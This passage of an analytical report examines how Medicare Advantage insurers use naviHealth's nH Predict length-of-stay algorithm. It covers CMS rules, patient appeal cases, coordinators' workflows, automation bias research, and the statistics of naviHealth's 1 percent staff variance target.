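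CMS addressed this more specifically in *Frequently Asked Questions related to Coverage Criteria and Utilization Management Requirements*, a memo it sent to all Medicare Advantage insurers on February 6, 2024. Insurers may use software to predict a length of stay, but they may not end post-acute care based on that prediction alone. Before issuing a notice ending payment, the insurer must re-assess the patient and find that the patient no longer meets the level-of-care test at that time. If the patient uses the fast appeal process, the insurer must prove that its decision was correct and give a specific explanation.

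CMS reasons in the memo that published coverage criteria stay fixed, so an insurer cannot use artificial intelligence to shift them over time. A length-of-stay model that learns from new records will change its estimates for the same kind of patient. This is harmless when the model is used for planning, but would be unlawful if its estimate decided coverage. CMS also tells insurers to check, before adopting a tool, that it does not worsen existing bias or introduce new bias.

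CMS does not allow an insurer to end payment on the basis of a prediction alone. The insurer may still schedule a review for the predicted day and end payment the same day, provided that someone has re-assessed the patient and found no further need for daily skilled care. CMS does not specify how thorough the re-assessment must be or require that the reviewer not see the prediction. A reviewer who knows that the algorithm predicted a 17-day stay may read an ambiguous therapy note as a sign that the patient is ready to leave, and the paperwork could look the same whether or not the prediction influenced the decision.

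### Later federal changes and state laws

CMS proposed further rules on artificial intelligence in November 2024, near the end of the Biden administration. The proposal would have prohibited insurers from discriminating against members when using AI, according to Patil and Graham's *The Trump Administration's First Regulatory Action on Medicare Advantage* (2025). CMS's fact sheet of April 4, 2025, *Contract Year 2026 Policy and Technical Changes to the Medicare Advantage Program*, lists the AI guardrails among three provisions that the agency, by then under the Trump administration, chose not to finalize. CMS acknowledged broad interest in regulating AI and promised to keep considering it, according to RISE's *First look at the 2026 Medicare Advantage final rule*. The agency also put off its proposals on insurers' internal coverage criteria, according to the American Hospital Association's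 *CMS releases final rule 2026 Medicare Advantage prescription drug plans* (2025).

The withdrawn proposal dealt with discrimination, so the 2023 rule still applied and insurers were no freer to end a stay based on a prediction. CMS also finalized a clarification that the appeal rules cover decisions an insurer makes while a patient is receiving care, although under the 2024 memo patients could already appeal the termination of a nursing-home stay. Most of the new provisions apply from January 1, 2026, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2025).

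CMS has since issued its annual rule for 2027, covered in the law firm Sheppard Mullin's *Ready For 2027?* (April 20, 2026). As of July 9, 2026, section 422.101 still required insurers to follow Medicare's nursing-facility criteria, consider the individual patient and publish any internal criteria. The section does not mention algorithms or artificial intelligence. The limit on using a predicted stay comes from the duty to consider the individual patient, as CMS interpreted it in the 2024 memo. A future administration could withdraw the memo more easily than rewrite the regulation.

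Several states have passed their own laws. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, requires a licensed physician or other qualified health professional to make decisions on medical necessity. It also bars insurers' software from denying care for lack of medical necessity or relying solely on group data. These requirements closely resemble CMS's rules for Medicare Advantage insurers, but SB 1120 almost certainly doesn't apply to those insurers. Under the federal Medicare statute, the standards for Medicare Advantage override state laws on those plans, except for laws on licensing and solvency. A state could try to present its AI rule as a condition of an insurer's license, but that argument looks weak because the rule concerns how insurers decide coverage, which CMS already regulates. SB 1120 may therefore help Californians with commercial insurance through an employer, but those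 in Medicare Advantage plans have to rely on the federal rules.

### Two stays under the test

Frances Walter's and Dolores Millam's cases predate the 2023 rule, but the skilled-care test was already in place. Ross and Herman obtained records of both cases.

| | Frances Walter, 2019 | Dolores Millam, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Insurer | Security Health Plan | UnitedHealthcare |
| Predicted stay | 16.6 days | 15 days |
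| End of payment | Day 17 | Shortly after the predicted date |
| Clinical notes | Pain at the top of the scale; unable to dress, use the bathroom or push a walker without help | Unable to put weight on her left leg; staff moved her with a mechanical lift; needed 24-hour care |
| Reason for ending payment | She had recovered enough to go home | She no longer met Medicare's coverage requirements |
| Judge's finding | The insurer's decision was "at best, speculative" | The insurer had given no good reason to deny care to someone still "a safety risk" |

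Walter's case has the clearest link between the prediction and the decision. naviHealth staff repeatedly referred to the estimate when they assessed whether she met Medicare's requirements. Two days before the insurer issued the denial, a naviHealth medical director cited the 16.6-day estimate in asserting that she had recovered enough that she no longer met Medicare's criteria. The estimate could not support that conclusion because it was available near the start of her stay and so contained no information about how her shoulder had healed by the third week.

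The notes do not fully establish her claim. Help with dressing and using the toilet is personal care, and severe pain doesn't automatically require a skilled service. Her claim would depend on whether she needed daily therapy for her shoulder and her walking, or a nurse to manage her pain because she was allergic to pain medicine. An insurer that examined those needs could have argued that a therapist could treat her at home, but it would have had to explain how, since she lived alone and could not push a walker without help. The judge found the insurer's conclusion speculative and decided that Walter was owed payment for more than three weeks of care. By then, more than a year had passed, and she had spent her life savings and enrolled in Medicaid, the program for people with low incomes.

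Millam's prediction conflicted with her treatment plan from the outset. Even if her doctor's six weeks without weight on the leg began on August 3, when she entered the facility, they would have lasted until mid-September. The algorithm's 15 days ended around August 18. Her daughter received notice that payment had stopped at 4 p.m. on a Friday a few days later. (Ross and Herman elsewhere place the denial in early August, which would put it before the predicted date, but their more detailed account supports the later timing.)

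In cases like Millam's, insurers can reasonably argue that a patient who can't stand on a broken leg may be able to do little therapy until it heals, and may mostly need lifting, washing and help with meals in the meantime. Livanta, the outside organization that reviewed her appeal, agreed with UnitedHealthcare and found no medical issues that called for daily skilled nursing. But Millam also had coronary artery disease, diabetes, high blood pressure and chronic pain. Her situation was close to the regulation's example of the patient with diabetes and angina, for whom managing a set of simple services is itself skilled care. A speech therapist had also recorded memory problems that made it unsafe for her to handle her own medication. In November 2020, the judge ordered payment in full.

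Two sets of reviewers reached opposite conclusions about Millam under the same test. The records that Ross and Herman describe show that her predicted stay was much shorter than her doctor had planned and that her coverage ended soon after the predicted discharge date. Unlike Walter's records, they don't show a reviewer citing the prediction as a reason.

### The company's "guide" defense

naviHealth told Ross and Herman that nH Predict is a guide and "is not used to make coverage determinations", which follow Medicare's criteria and the member's plan. Aaron Albright, a naviHealth spokesperson, told KFF Health News that the predicted lengths of stay "are estimates only". Heather Soule of UnitedHealthcare added that medical directors or other clinical staff, "not technology tools", make every final decision to refuse or cut short care on grounds of medical necessity. She described the company's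 practices as already consistent with the 2023 rule.

The known cases are consistent with Soule's account of who signs the denial. A medical director reviewed Walter's stay, and no document from her case or Millam's shows the software issuing a denial by itself. But the tool may still have played a part in coverage decisions. The director in Walter's case used the estimate to support a statement about Medicare coverage, which is hard to reconcile with naviHealth's claim. Under the 2024 memo, the director could lawfully have cited the estimate only alongside a new assessment that justified the decision without it.

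Matching dates are weaker evidence, because even an accurate tool would sometimes predict the day a patient really was ready to leave. In February 2023, Security Health Plan moved to end payment for Ken Drost, an 87-year-old recovering from hip surgery, after exactly the 16 days that naviHealth had predicted. Judging whether he was ready requires clinical evidence. He still needed help to get out of bed and walk, and he stayed another week at a cost of $2,624. His insurer agreed to pay just before a hearing, so no judge decided whether he had met the test.

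Judith Sullivan was 76 and recovering from major surgery in a Connecticut nursing home when UnitedHealthcare stopped paying in March 2023. She could walk only a few feet, with one physical therapist next to her and another behind, and could not climb the stairs to her front door. The facility's administrator, a nurse, thought traditional Medicare would probably have covered her. Neither the nH Predict report nor the denial notice mentioned the stairs or her surgical wound, which needed a new dressing every day. When she contested the denial, the judge still sided with UnitedHealthcare, which had sent nobody to the hearing, and left her with a bill of $10,406.36 for 18 more days in the nursing home.

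KFF Health News does not report the judge's reasons. One may have been that the regulation classes dressing changes for an uninfected surgical wound as personal care, along with routine colostomy care, which Sullivan also needed. Daily training from physical therapists would have been a stronger ground for coverage. An insurer can ignore important facts about a patient and still reach a decision that a judge will uphold, so the omissions in Sullivan's file don't prove that UnitedHealthcare wrongly ended her coverage.

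## Acting on the date: the work of care coordinators and medical directors

A care coordinator puts together the patient's file and either asks for more days or recommends an end to payment. A physician who then reviews a proposed denial starts from that file.

Company documents show much of who does what, but some steps are described only by former employees. It is unclear how often medical directors look at the prediction before they sign.

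| Step | Who takes it | How outsiders know |
|---|---|---|
| Entering the patient's data in nH Predict | Care coordinator | Company documents; reporters' account of a coordinator at work |
| Discussing the date with the facility and family | Care coordinator | Company documents |
| Renewing payment while the patient still qualifies | Care coordinator, apparently | Job advertisement |
| Asking for days beyond the predicted date | Care coordinator | Former employees |
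| Ruling on that request | Medical director | Former employees |
| Denying further payment | Medical director | Company documents and statements |
| Citing the prediction in support of a denial | Medical director, in at least one case | Frances Walter's records; general practice unknown |

### The coordinator's week

UnitedHealth Group's *Skilled Inpatient Facility Care Coordinator* is a Nashville job advertisement for a licensed nurse or therapist with at least three years' clinical experience. The coordinator visits the nursing home, assesses each patient's function every week and reviews "targets for Length of Stay" with the facility's staff and the family. At weekly rounds, the coordinator briefs a naviHealth senior manager or medical director. UnitedHealth Group's *Skilled Inpatient Care Coordinator*, an Oklahoma advertisement that closed in May 2024, lists nH Predict as an assessment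 tool, along with Medicare's criteria and InterQual, commercial care guidelines that UnitedHealth acquired in 2022. The company was therefore still recruiting people to use nH Predict after CMS's February 2024 memo.

The coordinator whom Ross and Herman observed in 2023 had 27 patients, and in one recent week had 40. In a 40-hour week, that leaves an average of about an hour and a half per patient, or one hour in the busier week, for records, calls and meetings. The coordinator told them it was impossible to process everything correctly and call everyone. A coordinator with so little time has a reason to accept the algorithm's prediction, which is already on the screen.

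A training document told coordinators to discuss the predicted discharge date twice with both the patient and the nursing home's clinicians. They were to mention the tentative date on the first visit, so that a later denial would not leave the patient "surprised", and again 24 to 48 hours before the denial. Coordinators had to log each conversation, and managers audited the logs. Ross and Herman also report that naviHealth told coordinators to time their reviews so that patients could leave on the exact day predicted.

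Families get little warning. *Son of Medicare* (2024), an episode of the podcast *An Arm and a Leg*, replays Gloria Bent's testimony to a Senate committee that nursing home staff told her to expect two days between a denial notice and the discharge date. On that timetable, a stay due to end on day 17 requires a notice on day 15, with the second scripted talk on day 13 or 14. The coordinator has to judge whether the patient will be ready on day 17 from the patient's condition several days earlier. If the patient develops a fever on day 16, the denial will already have gone out.

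Another training document, updated soon after the 2020 purchase, prepared coordinators for objections from nursing homes. If the patient had a feeding tube, coordinators were to point out that tube feeding counts as skilled care only if it supplies at least 26 percent of daily calories. This is a fair point, since the threshold comes from Medicare's rules. If a nurse argued more generally that it was unsafe for the patient to leave, coordinators were to reply in part that the prediction rested on a "severity-adjusted" comparison with similar patients, and to ask, "Why would this patient be any different?" A naviHealth spokesperson said the document was meant to draw out evidence for a longer stay. The question does invite evidence, but it presumes that the average applies unless the nurse can show otherwise, whereas Medicare's test starts from the patient's own needs.

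Accounts also differ on who gets to see the prediction. naviHealth says it shares the tool's outcome report with providers and caregivers. Christine Huberty, a Wisconsin lawyer who gives free help to Medicare members, said nobody ever showed the report to her clients and she often found it only after filing a legal complaint. In its reply to Ross and Herman, naviHealth made the narrower claim that it routinely shares the tool's findings "if not the report itself". Both accounts could be true, because a family can hear a date without learning how anyone arrived at it. This happened to Bent. The caller didn't mention an algorithm when telling her to arrange long-term care for her husband by July 4, or think about moving out of her house within three weeks because it wasn't wheelchair accessible.

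### Who can grant more days

According to the Nashville advertisement, the coordinator carries out all reviews during a stay and updates the authorizations. The coordinator forwards requests that "cannot be approved for continued stay" to a physician, who issues the formal notice ending coverage where appropriate. Apparently, a coordinator can extend payment alone, but only a physician can end it. That would be a sensible safeguard, because a tired or hurried coordinator's mistakes could only favor the patient.

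Former staff describe less freedom than that. They told Ross and Herman that a medical director made the final decision to extend or deny care, while coordinators chose whether to press for more days or recommend a denial. Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist whom naviHealth fired in 2023, and two other coordinators said that most of their requests for extensions failed, when coordinators dared to make them. Perhaps coordinators could renew payment freely up to the predicted date and needed a physician's agreement to go past it, but there is no such rule in the advertisement or the former staff's accounts.

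Two cases involving stairs show how differently coordinators could treat the predicted date. In a testimonial that naviHealth published, a nurse at a partner facility recalls a patient who was nervous about the stairs at home. The coordinator helped extend his stay so that he could practice. Lynch had a 78-year-old patient who couldn't manage his stairs after knee surgery when the predicted date arrived. Her manager told her to ask whether the nursing home had taught him to "butt bump" up and down them. The facility's head of rehabilitation refused, saying it wasn't safe. Lynch herself thought Medicare's rules didn't seem to support a longer stay for this man, so she objected less to the coverage decision than to the question she had to ask. Both accounts may be biased, since the testimonial is marketing and Lynch is a dismissed employee. Still, naviHealth's own advertising describes a coordinator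 departing from the date, so the company can hardly object to the practice.

Coordinators seem to have had less discretion after UnitedHealth's Optum division bought naviHealth in May 2020. Ross and Herman's sources said that staff had previously treated the prediction as a first guess and used their own judgment. Optum then standardized training for a larger clinical workforce, and the standards often favored the cheapest type of care and the predicted date. Staff who repeatedly sought exceptions had to explain themselves to managers, who asked whether they needed retraining. "It was very much about following the algorithms," one former medical reviewer said. A former coordinator supported the tool because it got people home sooner, where they usually want to be and are less likely to catch an infection, but agreed that managers wanted staff to keep the date in mind.

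### The 2021 dispute over infusions

In 2021 coordinators in at least two states noticed that medical directors were ending payment for seriously ill patients whom the coordinators had clearly marked as not ready to leave. Several of these patients needed daily infusions to treat infections. Ross and Herman obtained the internal messages in which staff complained. In two cases, patients needed intravenous antibiotics for days after the algorithm's predicted discharge date. One employee had raised such a case twice, and the medical director still denied it. Another called infusions "pretty clear cut-and-dried", because Medicare classes them as skilled care.

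A supervisor responded to complaints about one physician who kept overturning recommendations for more care. The supervisor said the physician "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing," told staff to keep documenting their cases as well as they could, and said some poor decisions were inevitable with so many complicated cases.

naviHealth replied through a senior clinical manager, who said the company was not aware of complaints about denials for patients on intravenous antibiotics, or of complaints that a physician wasn't reading coordinators' reports. Its physicians, the manager said, are trained to read every document in a case and to decide by Medicare's rules. The first part of this is difficult to square with the messages, in which a supervisor discusses exactly those complaints. It is possible that the supervisor never passed them on.

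The messages don't prove that the denials were unlawful. Casey Schwarz, a lawyer at the nonprofit Medicare Rights Center, which helps members with coverage, said she couldn't judge without the details, but her organization had won appeals in similar situations. A patient can sometimes have infusions at home. In one of the cases, the family wasn't comfortable giving them. Prashant Vaishnava, a former medical director at another company that manages care for insurers, said that is a reason not to discharge the patient.

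The messages also don't establish why the physicians refused. They may have deferred to the prediction, as Ross and Herman conclude, but they may instead have believed that a visiting nurse could do the job, or not read far enough to learn about the infusion. The predicted date has more influence when a physician doesn't read the notes, because it is one of the few things about the patient that takes no time to absorb. Whatever the reason, these coordinators did what human oversight is supposed to do. They saw that a date was wrong for a particular patient and objected in writing, but they had no power to change the outcome.

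### Documents about who gets in

The U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations obtained UnitedHealthcare's records of how requests moved through the system. Most of these records concern admission, which is decided before the question of when a stay should end.

A diagram in a January 2022 presentation about naviHealth follows an imaginary patient from the hospital onward. According to the notes under it, the coordinator "completes nH Predict to determine optimal" placement while the patient is still in the hospital. For health plan members, the coordinator then issues the authorization. naviHealth's *Inpatient Care Coordinator* (2021), an advertisement for the hospital job, also makes the coordinator responsible for identifying the right setting. UnitedHealthcare told the Senate staff that the presentation was wrong if it implied that nH Predict decided admissions. Nobody could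 establish who wrote the notes or for whom. However, a current and a former employee told Ross and Herman that naviHealth did use the algorithm to screen requests for skilled nursing, and the current employee said the practice stopped in the summer of 2023. Asked about this, the company said only that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions.

Other limits on admission did not depend on a prediction. Internal rules barred frontline reviewers, mostly nurses and therapists, from approving skilled nursing for most nursing-home residents, for people whose dementia affected their ability to take part in therapy, and for patients with wounds, even wounds that exposed bone. These requests had to go to a physician. The two employees said physicians usually refused them. naviHealth disputed that but said it did not know its denial rates. It also said complex cases needed a physician's expertise.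 On November 8, 2023, managers told reviewers to drop the rules and use more discretion. The company attributed the change to an internal review, not to federal scrutiny. The same current employee said managers then asked reviewers to record their approvals for nursing-home residents in a spreadsheet. The spokesperson said she was unaware of that directive.

In April 2022, naviHealth told the staff who took admission requests by phone to work through a set of questions with the hospital or other provider. It warned them, "Do NOT guide providers or give providers answers to the questions." The warning appeared in each of the five possible sections of the call. The stated aim was to get the right members to the right level of care and to make calls consistent with the online form. An insurer has a good reason not to coach callers, who might otherwise say whatever secures an approval. But a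 hospital employee who doesn't know that a patient's bad balance matters may leave it out, and the staff member taking the call, who does know, is not allowed to prompt her.

The December 2022 documents describe a December 7 meeting where UnitedHealthcare employees discussed an artificial intelligence "opportunity" for naviHealth. The group wanted to avoid appeals and reversals by making "the correct decision early in the process." At a follow-up on January 9, 2023, participants noted many appeals and reversals in post-acute care and asked whether machine learning could flag new cases similar to ones that patients had appealed.

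The Senate staff suspect that the company wanted to be correct mainly where a patient was likely to appeal. The emails also fit a more favorable reading, since past reversals are a readily available source of information on where reviewers go wrong, and one of the group's concrete ideas was to collect better clinical information at the start. A second look at every denial of a flagged type would also help patients who never appeal, whereas a second look only at denials likely to be appealed would leave other patients with their wrongful denials. The emails don't show which the company would have done, and they record an idea under discussion, not a working tool.

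### Humana's rules for contractors

Humana, which has used naviHealth since 2017, put its limits on automation in writing. A policy created in August 2020 and updated in September 2022 provides that clinicians who use such tools keep the authority to decide. A November 2022 policy prefers the term "augmented intelligence", to "put humans in the loop for purposes of decision-making". It adds that some contractors may use "Artificial Intelligence" in their work for Humana and are covered by the guidelines "where applicable". (The Senate report's summary dates this clause to August 2020, but the fuller account in its body gives November 2022.)

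The Senate staff infer from the change of adjective that naviHealth may have had more freedom to leave people out of decisions. This inference is weak, because the clause places contractors under Humana's guidelines. The loose phrase "where applicable" is a better reason for concern than the word "artificial". The Senate staff acknowledge that they found no evidence of how far Humana used predictions to deny care. In response to a class action lawsuit over its denials, Humana said that only physician medical directors issue them.

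Humana's training records show that in June 2020, seven reviewers considered the same sample request for a long-term acute care hospital. Four would have denied it and three would have approved it. Trained people applying the same guidelines to the same facts can evidently disagree, so slight pressure in one direction could change many decisions. In late 2021, Humana held two larger sessions on these hospitals, each with more than 120 reviewers. The "correct" answer was denial both times, and the slides for the second session stressed that the hospitals were a "high cost intervention". Humana taught standard criteria, and its other training included cases that reviewers should approve. But in the second session it reminded clinicians of the price while they practiced judging medical need, and no algorithm was involved.

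### Deferring to a machine

Automation bias is the tendency to trust a machine's output more than its accuracy justifies. It can lead a person to act on bad advice or to miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. For instance, a medical director who trusts the predicted date might not look for a surgical wound that the report leaves out.

Automation bias means trusting a tool's output too readily, which is different from obeying it under pressure. The coordinators who protested in 2021 were not showing this bias, since they thought the prediction was wrong and were overruled. Nor is someone who privately disagrees with a date but goes along with it to keep her job. The two problems need different remedies, because warning staff about the tool's errors may help a reviewer who trusts it too readily, but not one who already knows the date is wrong and will be held accountable for missing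 it.

A researcher could test whether medical directors have this bias by giving matched files to two groups of reviewers and showing the prediction to only one group. Nobody appears to have published such a test for discharge dates. UnitedHealthcare tested two other tools in early 2021, both for prior authorization. The first, Machine-Assisted Prior Authorization, points a clinician to the parts of a record that are relevant to a request. It cut review time by six to ten minutes per request, and a company committee approved it in April. When committee members asked about bias, they were told that the doctor or nurse remained responsible for checking the evidence. The minutes describe the tool as "never a valid source to justify approval or denial".

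The second tool, the HCE Auto Authorization Model, sorted requests into those it could approve at once and those that needed a person. In testing, reviews got faster and clinicians denied more requests. The company said the clinicians had found evidence against approval that "the original review" had missed. That may well be right, since better access to a record should turn up more reasons both to approve and to refuse. But the minutes don't include the size of the increase or any sign that someone independent checked the extra denials. The committee tentatively approved the model the following month. This is the most directly relevant test for reviewers whose employers save money on each denial. It shows that a tool can change clinicians' decisions, but it doesn't establish whether those decisions get better.

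The best evidence that people and algorithms can do well together comes from child protection. Grimon and Mills (2026, *Better Together?*) ran a randomized trial with a sample of 4,681 in a US county where small teams of social workers decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random set of families, the teams could choose to consult a score from 1 to 20 predicting the risk that the authorities would remove a child from home within two years. The teams consulted it in at least 73 percent of those decisions.

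Where teams had access to the score, children had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injury, although the overall share of families investigated did not change. Workers shifted investigations toward children who were in fact at greater risk of harm, but did not investigate high-scoring children more often. Notes from the meetings suggest this happened because the score replaced some of the work of digging through a family's history, and teams paid more attention to what the algorithm left out, such as a recent change at home. The tool also appeared to narrow gaps in harm between groups of children, but those estimates were not statistically significant.

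Grimon and Mills also describe a trial by Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2022) of a similar tool at another agency. Teams spent slightly less time in discussion and changed some of their decisions about whom to investigate. The pandemic disrupted the trial, which was too small to show whether children were better off. Time saved is easy to measure, but faster reviews can go with better or worse decisions, so the six to ten minutes that UnitedHealthcare saved do not show whether its decisions improved. The opposite error to automation bias is also common. Grimon and Mills cite several earlier studies in which experts overrode an algorithm when they would have done better to follow it, so departures from nH Predict were not necessarily good for the patient.

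The child protection result makes the general idea behind naviHealth more plausible. Like the social workers, a coordinator with 27 patients has information the algorithm lacks, and could use the time a prediction saves to concentrate on the stairs or the infusion, which is close to how former staff describe the job before 2020. But a discharge date is very nearly a decision already, whereas a risk score of 14 leaves the team to decide what to do. The social workers also discussed each case in a group, while the sources describe naviHealth's physicians ruling on files that a coordinator had prepared. Most importantly, the agency investigated the same share of families with the tool as without it, and no manager stood to gain if workers agreed with the score. An insurer does gain when it pays for fewer days, and naviHealth judged coordinators by how closely stays matched the prediction.

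Another of Grimon and Mills's analyses is relevant to that policy. They used the data to estimate what would have happened if the county had forced workers to investigate children with high scores, or had let the algorithm decide alone. The trial couldn't test the first rule directly, and the second would have been legally and practically impossible. Workers who were free to depart from the score probably did better than either rule would have, even though the algorithm predicted risk well.

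## Judging staff by how closely stays match the prediction

For 2022, naviHealth set its care coordinators a target of keeping patients' stays within 3 percent of the length nH Predict had estimated. For 2023, it narrowed the margin to less than 1 percent. Ross and Herman published both figures in November 2023, and later accounts of the staff target rely heavily on their article.

### Documents and interviews

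Two internal documents contain the 1 percent figure. One lists a single coordinator's performance goals for 2023, including an instruction to "ensure appropriate utilization" by keeping a variance of "<1% overall" from the estimated length of stay. The coordinator's 2022 goal was less than 3 percent. The other document, a presentation for a larger group of employees, tracks their monthly variance against the 1 percent target, how many patients they handled per day, and what share they spoke to in person. These coordinators met the target early in 2023, but their variance had risen above 1 percent by the summer.

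Ross and Herman interviewed three former coordinators, all licensed therapists, two of whom spoke anonymously. They said that missing the target exposed them to discipline and possibly dismissal, even when Medicare's rules justified the extra days. One said that after the Optum takeover the algorithm became "a tool that you'd better make it happen or there's consequences."

Amber Lynch is the only one of the three who gave her name. She said her supervisors held her first to 3 percent and then to 1 percent, which she called "insane" because it left no room for a patient who caught pneumonia or Covid. naviHealth put her on a performance plan, gave her chances to improve and fired her in the spring of 2023. She said it fired her for missing performance goals, including length of stay, and for late paperwork, which she blamed on her caseload. Her dismissal supports her claim that the target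 counted, but it doesn't show that the company would fire someone over the target alone. She said that by the end she saw herself as "just a moneymaker for this company," and that she could have met the numbers only by disregarding what patients needed.

Michelle Freed's mother, who was 69 and had a UnitedHealth plan, was in a California nursing facility after back surgery that led to an infection, sepsis and a coma. Freed, who was training as a nurse practitioner, pressed a naviHealth coordinator to explain the denials. She recalled the coordinator telling her, "You have to stay in your lane or else." Freed took this to mean that her mother's care had to keep to a set timeline regardless of complications. The remark is secondhand and includes no percentage, but it matches what the former employees said.

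Some retellings claim or imply more than this evidence shows. The *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) against UnitedHealth states that employees who deviate from the prediction "are disciplined and terminated". It cites Ross and Herman in one place and in another relies on "information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party believes without firsthand knowledge. Ars Technica's *UnitedHealth uses AI model with 90% error rate to deny care* (2023) calls the targets "requirements" and omits how naviHealth calculated them. HEALTH CARE un-covered's *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* mentions the threat of discipline right after internal documents, so a reader could easily think the documents established the threat too. None of the three adds independent evidence about the target.

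UnitedHealth denied that naviHealth "uses or incentivizes employees to use a tool to deny care" and said it considers a wide variety of factors when it reviews staff. A naviHealth spokesperson said the 1 percent target was based on company-wide data and was one of several metrics. She said supervisors would look more closely at the possible reasons if coordinators missed the target, but the company would not apply it to an individual patient's care or judge an employee by it alone.

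The presentation partly supports her because it covers other metrics. But it also tracks coordinators against the 1 percent line, and the goals document assigns the figure to one employee, so the target was not only company-wide. She may have meant that naviHealth chose the number based on company-wide results. It is unclear whether anyone's pay depended on the target, whether medical directors had one too, or whether it outlasted 2023. UnitedHealth may have to reveal some of this because the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) covers evaluation, pay and discipline records for coordinators and medical directors.

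### An average over many patients

According to Ross and Herman, naviHealth calculated the variance for a coordinator's patients as a group. If the algorithm allotted ten patients a total of 100 days, they could stay a total of 101.

A limit on each patient's stay would have been almost impossible to meet. One percent of 17 days is about four hours, and 3 percent is about twelve. Facilities bill by the day, and a stay that runs one day over is within 1 percent only if the prediction was at least 100 days, the most Medicare covers. Rounding to a whole day could also break a 1 percent limit. Frances Walter's predicted stay was 16.6 days, so a 17-day stay would have been 2.4 percent over.

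A target based on an average is easier to meet because short stays offset long ones. Suppose a coordinator has 20 patients, each predicted to stay 17 days, for a total of 340 days. The 2022 target of 3 percent allows 10.2 extra days, and the 2023 target of 1 percent allows 3.4. If 19 patients leave on schedule and one needs ten more days of intravenous antibiotics, the total is 350 days, or 2.9 percent over. The coordinator meets the 2022 target but misses the 2023 target by almost seven days. To meet it, she needs one other patient to leave a week early, or seven others to leave a day early.

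A stay can exceed the prediction by more than ten days. A former coordinator described a stroke patient, paralyzed on her right side, for whom the algorithm predicted a 20-day stay. Severely impaired stroke patients stay almost twice that long on average. If she had stayed for the average time, her extra days alone would have been about five times the 1 percent allowance for all 20 patients.

Toby Edelman, a lawyer at the Center for Medicare Advocacy, a nonprofit that represents Medicare patients, thinks such performance goals conflict with *Fox v. Bowen*. In that 1987 case, a federal judge ruled that nursing home patients have a right to an individual assessment of their need for daily physical therapy, and that the companies handling Medicare claims may not use unauthorized blanket rules. "These algorithms are much more than rules of thumb," Edelman told Ross and Herman. naviHealth says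 its physicians do assess each patient individually. The averaging also weakens her argument somewhat, since the target does not set the length of any one patient's stay. But the coordinator who has to make up seven days must find them in the stays of patients whose medical needs have not changed.

### Short stays and bad luck

According to the goals document, the 1 percent target counted "short stays", in which a patient quickly returns to the hospital or chooses to recover at home. The previous year's document did not mention them. Counting these stays could matter more than the change from 3 percent to 1 percent.

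Suppose one of the 20 patients returns to the hospital on day 3, 14 days earlier than predicted. If those 14 days count, the other 19 patients can together exceed their predictions by 17.4 days and still meet the 1 percent target. If the 2022 calculation left such stays out, the 3 percent target would have allowed those 19 patients only 9.7 extra days, so the new target would be easier to meet for this caseload. Counting short stays would also improve a coordinator's numbers when a patient had a setback. We don't know whether naviHealth counted them in 2022, so it isn't certain that the 2023 target was harder in practice, although the former coordinators clearly felt that it was.

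Luck also affects the result, especially for small groups. The table below assumes that every prediction is 17 days, that predictions are right on average and that staff do nothing to change a stay. It uses the standard deviation of the ten example patients' stays, 6.4 days, which is close to the typical error in the Taiwanese study. The last column gives the standard deviation of the group's total, which is how much the total typically differs from the predicted total by chance.

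| Patients | Predicted days | 3 percent allowance | 1 percent allowance | Typical chance deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 6.4 |
| 20 | 340 | 10.2 | 3.4 | 28 |
| 500 | 8,500 | 255 | 85 | 142 |
| 100,000 | 1,700,000 | 51,000 | 17,000 | about 2,000 |

Chance alone would put a coordinator over the 1 percent target about 45 percent of the time with 20 patients, and more than a quarter of the time with 500. The allowance grows in proportion to the number of patients, but the chance deviation grows only with its square root, so the allowance is the smaller of the two until about 1,400 patients. A coordinator with 27 patients at a time and 17-day stays sees about 580 a year and would need more than two years to reach that number, but naviHealth's presentation showed results by the month.

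A 1 percent margin is sensible for a whole company. If naviHealth did derive the figure from company-wide data, it may have taken a number that was stable across hundreds of thousands of stays and applied it to individual employees, whose results vary far more.

These calculations favor the tool because they assume its predictions are right on average. If nH Predict uses records from facilities that discharge patients unusually quickly, as naviHealth's white paper suggests it might, patients in ordinary facilities will tend to stay longer than predicted and their coordinators will usually miss the target. It is also unclear whether naviHealth measured the variance from the first estimate or the latest. If it used the latest, a patient who had a new stroke could get a longer prediction, and the extra days might not count against anyone.

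### Ways to meet the number

A coordinator can shorten some stays without harming anyone, and a length-of-stay target rewards coordinators for doing so. If a patient is well enough to leave but the wheelchair ramp isn't ready, the insurer may be paying for days that better planning would have avoided. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a tool for this planning, which helps coordinators arrange home care, order safety devices or find the patient somewhere else to live in good time.

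The 1 percent target also rewards referring borderline cases for possible denial. UnitedHealth says that about 1,500 coordinators handle stays already under way. They cannot deny coverage themselves, so they refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, who also review admissions. The company argues that the target can't cause a denial, since a physician makes that decision using Medicare's criteria. But STAT's *UnitedHealth faces class action lawsuit over algorithmic care denials in Medicare Advantage* (2023) reports that those physicians review recommendations from coordinators who are subject to the target.

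Both points are correct but incomplete. Suppose a patient on day 17 probably still needs daily therapy, but the notes contain little evidence of it. If the coordinator renews payment, every additional day counts against her. If she refers the case, a physician may end the stay without her having denied anything. A careful medical director would still approve the days, so physician review provides some protection. But the target gives coordinators a reason to refer more patients than they otherwise would, and each referral is another chance for a hurried reviewer to make a mistake. The coordinator in naviHealth's own testimonial would have hurt her figures when she helped extend a stay so that a patient could practice on stairs.

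A coordinator who is over her target can also schedule the next coverage review sooner. UnitedHealth says that coordinators use nH Predict to help set review dates, although the schedule ultimately depends on their clinical judgment.

A coordinator could also change the prediction, since coordinators fill in the form behind it. Rating a patient as slightly more dependent might produce a longer estimate, which would be easier to meet. Nobody has reported that coordinators did this. It would have helped patients stay longer, but it would also have made the company's data less reliable.

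### Why hitting the target doesn't prove the tool accurate

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down once a government uses them to control the economy. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its usual wording: when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure. The gap between predicted and actual days reasonably measures a tool's accuracy as long as nobody is trying to close it, but naviHealth's coordinators had to close it to do well in their jobs.

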